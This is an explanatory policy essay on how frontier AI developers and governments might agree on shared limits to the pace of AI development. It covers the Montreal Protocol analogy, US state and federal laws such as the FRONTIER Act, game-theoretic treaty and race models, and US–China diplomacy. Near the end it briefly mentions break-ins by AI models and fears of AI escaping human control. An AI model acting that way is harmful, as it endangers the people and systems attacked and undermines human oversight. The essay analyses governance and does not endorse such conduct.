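The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that harm the ozone layer, penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and stop buying some of their products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could be exempted if they proved they were meeting the treaty's limits. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had joined.

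The two devices reinforce each other. Suppose a hold-out in the example loses 0.6 for every developer that has joined, because members won't trade with it. With three members, a fourth developer gets 1 by joining and 1.2 by staying out. With four members, a fifth gets 2 by joining and 1.6 by staying out. The threshold brings in the first four, and the trade restrictions bring in the last two. Once all six have joined, a member that left would get 2 instead of 3.

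The treaty also rewarded joining. Poorer countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their switch to substitutes. China and India joined after members agreed on the fund. Every country in the United Nations had joined by 2009. Because members used restrictions and payments together, it is impossible to tell from this record how much the restrictions achieved alone.

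DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals at issue. In 1980 it helped found an industry alliance that resisted further regulation, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. In early March 1988 its chief executive still told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning and linked the loss to CFCs, and DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

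Historians disagree about how much DuPont acted on the science and how much on its business interests. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company was well placed to develop substitutes, but these cost more, and few customers would buy them while cheap CFCs were legal. A ban in the United States alone would have shifted sales to foreign producers, whereas an international limit would have created a market for the substitutes.

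Unlike DuPont, a frontier developer that slows down has no new product that the limit makes valuable, only an older model. It might be in DuPont's position if a law required safeguards that it had and its rivals lacked, but critics would then have reason to suspect it of seeking protection from competition.

Chip controls are the closest AI equivalent of the treaty's trade restrictions, because frontier developers need chips and few companies can make them. The United States has been tightening its controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centres abroad, and a push in Congress to make the strictest bans permanent. But these controls depend mainly on a developer's country. A Chinese developer that met every American safety standard would still be unable to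 buy the best chips, so the controls may slow it down but give it no reason to adopt the standards. The Montreal Protocol did give outsiders a reason to meet its limits, because countries that met them were exempt from the trade restrictions.

Cloud companies could refuse to rent computing power to a developer without a safety certificate. The largest ones, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop models themselves, so they would be deciding whether to serve competitors. Developers with their own data centres could ignore a refusal.

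Insurers would have less of a conflict. They could raise a developer's premiums or refuse to cover it if it left an agreement. But a developer needs cover only if courts are likely to make it pay for harm, or if a law requires it to insure. Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

Governments could make meeting safety requirements a condition of selling to them, as the procurement gate in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would do. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the gate relies on test methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. A developer with enough private customers could also do without the contracts. And a government can use its contracts to press a developer to loosen its limits, as the Defense Department did when it demanded that Anthropic drop two.

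### When breaking a promise is deception

Some promises become enforceable as soon as a company makes them to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power in privacy cases. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order not to do so again. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the order.

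A developer that advertised a promise to pause but secretly kept training could face a similar case. The first penalty would probably be light, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, who may care more about what a model can do.

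Deception law penalizes companies for secretly breaking an agreement but not for openly leaving it. Anthropic published and explained its February rewrite, so customers could see that the old promise was gone. A clause that lets a company adjust its safeguards protects it further. The law poses the least risk to companies that never promised anything, so it does little to get hold-outs to join, and it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

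### What the law requires so far

Legislators can reach companies that have promised nothing. In early December 2026 the main American measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Main demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with faster incident reports | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 |
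| Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency about frontier safety | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Minimum safeguards, audits and emergency orders | Before a House committee; sponsor rewriting it |
| Amodei's five principles | Mandatory tests, evaluators and limits on speed | An outline, not a bill |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which was previously voluntary. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. But the developer writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. As under deception law, a developer therefore takes less legal risk by openly changing its framework than by quietly violating it.

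Developers have also kept their legal documents apart from their main safety policies. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the Californian and European rules, while its main policy still covered practices that go beyond the law. Companies have good reasons to do this, since one document can't easily meet several legal definitions. But a promise to pause may then be in the document that is easier to abandon.

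*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued on 3 September, called for developers to go further than those laws by setting up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation.

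States also face federal opposition. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC sought comments in July 2026 on a policy statement saying that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no such power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah bill resembling SB 53 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

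### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would go beyond the state laws by letting a federal official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer meet its duty with a weak one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties below it:

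| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety report for each new model; incident reports |
| Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published framework; yearly audit |
| Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Constant assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

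A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. The developer could challenge the order, and the secretary would have to justify it. The power would cover every first-tier developer, so a company could not escape it by staying out of an industry agreement.

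The other main proposals differ on whether the government could block a release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a government centre would evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to keep up. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block or reverse a dangerous release. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have had the Commerce Department ask a federal court to do so, according to a company official quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

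The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines may be too small to deter the biggest companies. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million for a single violation that lasts a year. That is about 7% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but less than 1% for one that takes in $50 billion. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. In the six-developer example, a fine of just over 2 is enough if regulators catch every violator, but it has to exceed 4 if they catch only half.

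The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's objection that differing state rules are expensive. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

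Khan warns that if Congress sets a ceiling early, it could override working state laws before federal officials have the tests and assessors to replace them. Developers would then temporarily face fewer legal requirements than before. A floor avoids most of this gap because the stronger state rules stay in place.

The bill is some way from becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package. Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Unless Congress passes the bill by early January, it lapses and Trahan will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they would need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require,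 and more of them to override a presidential veto.

### How a floor removes the advantage of staying out

Amodei's essay of 30 November lists five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes what each would involve:

1. Developers would assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
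3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, would limit how quickly a powerful new model could help build its successor.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, and wants developers who comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

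The first three principles are standards, and the last two are shared limits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains neither limit, although Trahan's revision would add audits and disclosure about AI that helps to build AI. Without a binding limit, a developer in the six-developer example chooses between 3 for staying and 5 for leaving. If the law covers all six and regulators enforce it, nobody can get 5, so each developer chooses between supporting a law that gives everyone 3 and opposing it and getting nothing. A developer no longer has to trust its rivals, but it does have to trust the regulator to treat them all alike.

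Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on its successors for the first 14 days after training, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei suggests a wait four to six times as long for everyone. This is what one would expect from a company that will accept more delay if its rivals must wait too, though part of the gap may have other causes, such as the time needed to test the idea.

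A minimum standard helps only if companies can't meet it with paperwork alone. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could make them hard for an unwilling developer to game. Others think the principles are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the need to agree on a permitted pace, but regulators would still have to decide which models it covered, and a developer whose model was close to the threshold would have an incentive to understate what it could do.

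## Can rival governments agree on shared limits?

Congress could stop an American developer from leaving an agreement on the pace of AI development, but nobody has that power over the United States or China. A treaty between them would last only while each government preferred staying in it to leaving. Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties, and their results are discouraging for large groups of countries but less so for two.

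### Treaties that nobody can enforce

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside body can enforce. In a simple version, ten identical countries each decide how much to restrain a harmful activity. Every country gains 1 from each unit of restraint, whoever provides it, and a country that provides *q* units loses *q*²/2 by doing so.

A country acting alone counts only its own benefit, so it provides one unit of restraint. Beyond that, the added burden would outweigh the added benefit to that country. The ten countries provide 10 units in total, and each gets a net benefit of 10 − 0.5, or 9.5.

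Members of a coalition also count the benefit to one another. In a coalition of three, each member provides 3 units of restraint and loses 4.5 by doing so. The seven outsiders still provide 1 each, so the total is 16 and each member nets 11.5. If all ten countries join, each provides 10 units and loses 50, the total is 100, and each nets 50. But if one of the ten leaves and cuts its restraint to 1, the other nine provide 9 each, the total falls to 82, and the country that left nets 81.5.

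| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A coalition of three is barely stable, because a member gets a payoff of 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. A coalition of four is unstable. With three members and seven outsiders, all ten together get only about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

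Barrett also modelled a treaty as a repeated game in which countries could use only punishments they would not later want to call off. In both of Barrett's models, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource. Countries still sign such treaties, and had negotiated more than 140 by 1991, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The number of treaties is therefore a poor measure of how much restraint they produce.

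### Where AI differs

Far fewer countries matter in frontier AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The United States and China have only about two dozen frontier labs between them, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

In the same model, a treaty between only two countries is stable. Each gets 1.5 without the treaty and 2 with it. If either leaves, its payoff falls back to 1.5, because the treaty ends and the other country stops restraining itself too. A treaty among three countries is only just stable.

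That settles whether countries join, but they could still break their promises. If one of the two secretly provided 1 unit instead of 2, it would get 2.5 until the other noticed. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. An AI treaty would need to do the same, but hidden training runs may be harder to detect than emissions.

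In the ten-country example, every unit of restraint helps equally, but if the danger from AI depends mainly on the leader, one country racing ahead could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Free riding would then be less attractive, because the free rider would suffer the disaster too. But a country that leaves an AI treaty might also gain military power over the others, whereas leaving an environmental treaty only saves it money at their expense.

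### A race between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a race that includes both the shared disaster and the prize. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In their model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing one. Four parameters determine what they do:

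| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far the leader is ahead |
| Winner's advantage (*W*) | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of losing control (*C*) | How bad a catastrophe would be, if a safe win is worth 1 |
| Technological uncertainty (σ) | How far the result depends on things other than the gap |

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one side always wins in their formulas, so σ works more like luck.

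The paper describes four ways the race can end. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race, even if they expect this to end badly. In "Trust", a stag hunt, both states would do best by pausing together, but mutual distrust can still produce a race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

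Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above the first, it will pause if its rival pauses. Above the second, it will pause even if its rival races. Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ, which measures how much a state gains by racing against a rival that pauses. The thresholds are

*W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*P*/0.15 − 1 and 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1)*P*/0.15 − 1.

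Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. Two level rivals each have thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86. If one leads by 0.2, it has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will then pause alongside its rival however small the danger, and pause alone once *C* passes 1.35. The laggard's thresholds rise to 3.56 and 16.38. These values give the following outcomes:

| Cost of losing control | Level rivals | One state leads by 0.2 |
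|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds for level rivals fall to 0.81 and 5.91. If σ rises to 0.2 instead, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then improves a state's chances less. Trump's public view of the prize is close to *W* = 1. "You're probably not going to have a second place," he said when he signed the White House accord, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

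A mutual pause in this model favors the leader. One state still builds superintelligence, but does so safely, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 is the one that builds it 88% of the time. The laggard is therefore accepting a probable defeat, and if *W* is 1, it agrees only because it fears a catastrophe more than defeat.

The model also assumes that both states put the same value on *C*. If the leader thought it was 5 and the laggard thought it was 1, the leader would pause and the laggard would race. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, American polls and the creation of government safety institutes, but little of this evidence measures what Chinese leaders believe. They also leave out repeated moves, other countries, domestic politics and the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make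 a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, which would give both sides another reason to avoid racing.

### Keep a lead, or talk first?

Amodei wants developers in democracies to coordinate while the United States keeps China behind. In his September essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he says democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give themselves room to slow down. He also calls for an end to sales of advanced chips to China and for penalties for distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. Anthropic similarly argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies already have far more computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering that advantage.

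This is not strictly a plan to deal with China last. Amodei wrote that the three steps need not happen in order, and in November Amodei described the third as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The forms of coordination Amodei has discussed range from modest to very ambitious:

| Form of coordination | Amodei's view | Agreement by early December 2026 |
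|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Applauded it | Yes, in September |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Hoped Trump and Xi would agree to one in September | None reported |
| A global standards body | Wanted one, but thought it hard to give it "real teeth" | None reported |
| A joint limit on the pace of progress | Thought it "very difficult" because of military incentives | None reported |

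The remarks on biological weapons and on a speed limit appear in *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post whose author considers it suicidal to rely on China to honour any such agreement.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that a lead makes the leader more willing to pause, even alone. But it also raises the level of danger the laggard must perceive before it will pause, from 1.59 to 3.56 in the example. Chip controls could therefore make the United States more willing to accept a limit and China less willing.

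If the lead is big enough, China's refusal may matter less. With a gap of 0.2, a laggard that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. With a gap of 0.5, racing raises its chance from 0.7% to only 2.9%. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and considers whether it could pace development without China. By contrast, *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) describes the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

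The idea of a lead has its critics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei's argument does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination. *America First Meets Safety First* concedes that chip controls have slowed China but expects them only to delay its getting very powerful AI. A delay could still be useful to Amodei, who wants an extra year or two for safety research.

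Amodei's tone toward China may also make agreement harder. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though the study did not cover political leaders. He would rather start from what both countries stand to lose.

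In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual deal. He expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, whereas it could accept a mutual one. But Barrett warned in 2008 that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility, and China can retaliate, as it did with its rare earth exports in 2025.

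Promising to share the benefits could also help. In the example with a gap of 0.2, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the laggard's first threshold from 3.56 to 2.19. At a cost of 3, this would turn the laggard's race into a mutual pause. But China would have to trust the United States to share after winning, which would be hard for a rival to do.

### Starting with China in the room

Those who want to begin with China mostly propose small steps. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both countries meet regularly, without trading concessions. The two governments would discuss red lines only after rebuilding some trust, and would handle any talks on export controls separately. This approach avoids an early fight over chips, but it could be too slow if the AI race moves quickly.

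Other proposals would start with more. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, lists five goals for talks, beginning with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing safety techniques that add little capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

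These proposals resemble Barrett's 2008 recommendation to break the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons could survive even if talks on the pace of AI development failed. But governments may sign the easy agreements and never reach the hard one.

Some American critics reject shared limits altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing heavily in it. According to the Center for American Progress, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

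### How Beijing answered

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay within two days, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

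*China Daily*, another state newspaper, suspected that the American developers wanted to limit Chinese competition, please Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. It also wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper supported cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned dialogue on AI safety. Chinese standards officials have also warned that AI may escape human control.

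China's government had objected to the terms without ruling out all limits, but none of these replies included a limit that China would accept. Chan gives a reason to doubt that it would accept a slowdown soon. Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones and believe that AI is still a long way from rapidly accelerating its own progress. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and they worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, social unrest and children's safety. In the model's terms, China sees a smaller *C*, at least for now. Chan sees more room for cooperation on cyberattacks and runaway systems, which both governments fear.

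### What governments have agreed

Before 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would build on this record with a permanent dialogue that meets quarterly in a neutral country.

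The United States then moved away from international commitments. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text was too vague on global governance and national security. The declaration set no limits, so the refusals did little harm to safety, but the US refusal showed that the new administration would not sign even a mild joint text.

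The United States and China agreed to set up the incident channel in September 2026 at a three-day summit in Washington, where they also promised faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts valued the working groups, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either to slow its AI development.

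The dialogue also has a staffing problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models often lack political authority, and the officials who have it can't evaluate the models. Negotiators could therefore agree on a limit in principle but have nobody able to define it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so a limit on superintelligence would need a narrower definition.

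The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding on military AI, but his wording varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much more permissive. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader and vaguer report from China's official news agency that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

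No written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Even a written version would restrict how armies use AI but not how capable it becomes. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, so the two governments were negotiating safety while competing over chips, much as Amodei had recommended.

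### Britain's coalition

Britain, which refused to sign in Paris, now plans to use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation. The National reports that Andy Burnham will present his ideas at the group's December meeting in Florida. He has told lawmakers that AI has reached a "tipping point".

A coalition can start without the most reluctant government, but in Barrett's model it would achieve less. A coalition without the United States and China would have at most about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' figures. Its members could still require AI sold in their markets to meet safety rules. The coalition would have a much greater effect if the United States joined, since most frontier developers are based there.

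The Dumfries House Principles came out of confidential talks among companies, officials and academics. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises international discussions, ran the talks after King Charles's first meeting in September. The ten principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they also cover work, education, the environment and the fair sharing of benefits.

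Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told Associated Press that Britain can convene such meetings partly because it isn't competing with the two leading powers. But all six companies that The National lists at the launch are American or have American owners. The principles may help Britain explain its coalition to the public, but they don't give its negotiators a common position with China or a number to put in a treaty.

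### Have the developers moved any government?

So far, agreement among American developers has had little visible effect on the US government's position on how fast AI should advance. Bessent rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. Two days after the essay, when Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all supported it, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy". At the end of the month he was still describing AI as a race with one winner.

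The developers are more likely to have influenced the incident channel, since the July statement had asked for international cooperation. But people already expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI governance when the essay came out. The summer's break-ins by AI models also gave both governments a reason to want a channel, whatever the developers said.

American policy changed more clearly on chips, where Anthropic and Nvidia were on opposite sides. The government tightened its chip policy in November, during the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a Chinese national, so the change is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

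The developers' demand may have done some harm in China. The call for a joint slowdown came with a call to keep China behind, and state media treated the first as a cover for the second. Xi's later remarks about human control do not show a change in China's position, because Chinese officials had already raised that concern.

Britain's position has moved furthest, and Hassabis's support for a global pact probably helps Burnham promote one. But Burnham pointed to a recent surge in cyberattacks, so the developers were at most one influence among several.

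Domestic support can widen the range of deals a government could get approved at home, but it has little effect if the government doesn't want a deal. The developers also haven't agreed on what the United States should offer China in return for restraint. It would be better evidence of their influence if the United States proposed a specific limit and stated what China would get for accepting it.
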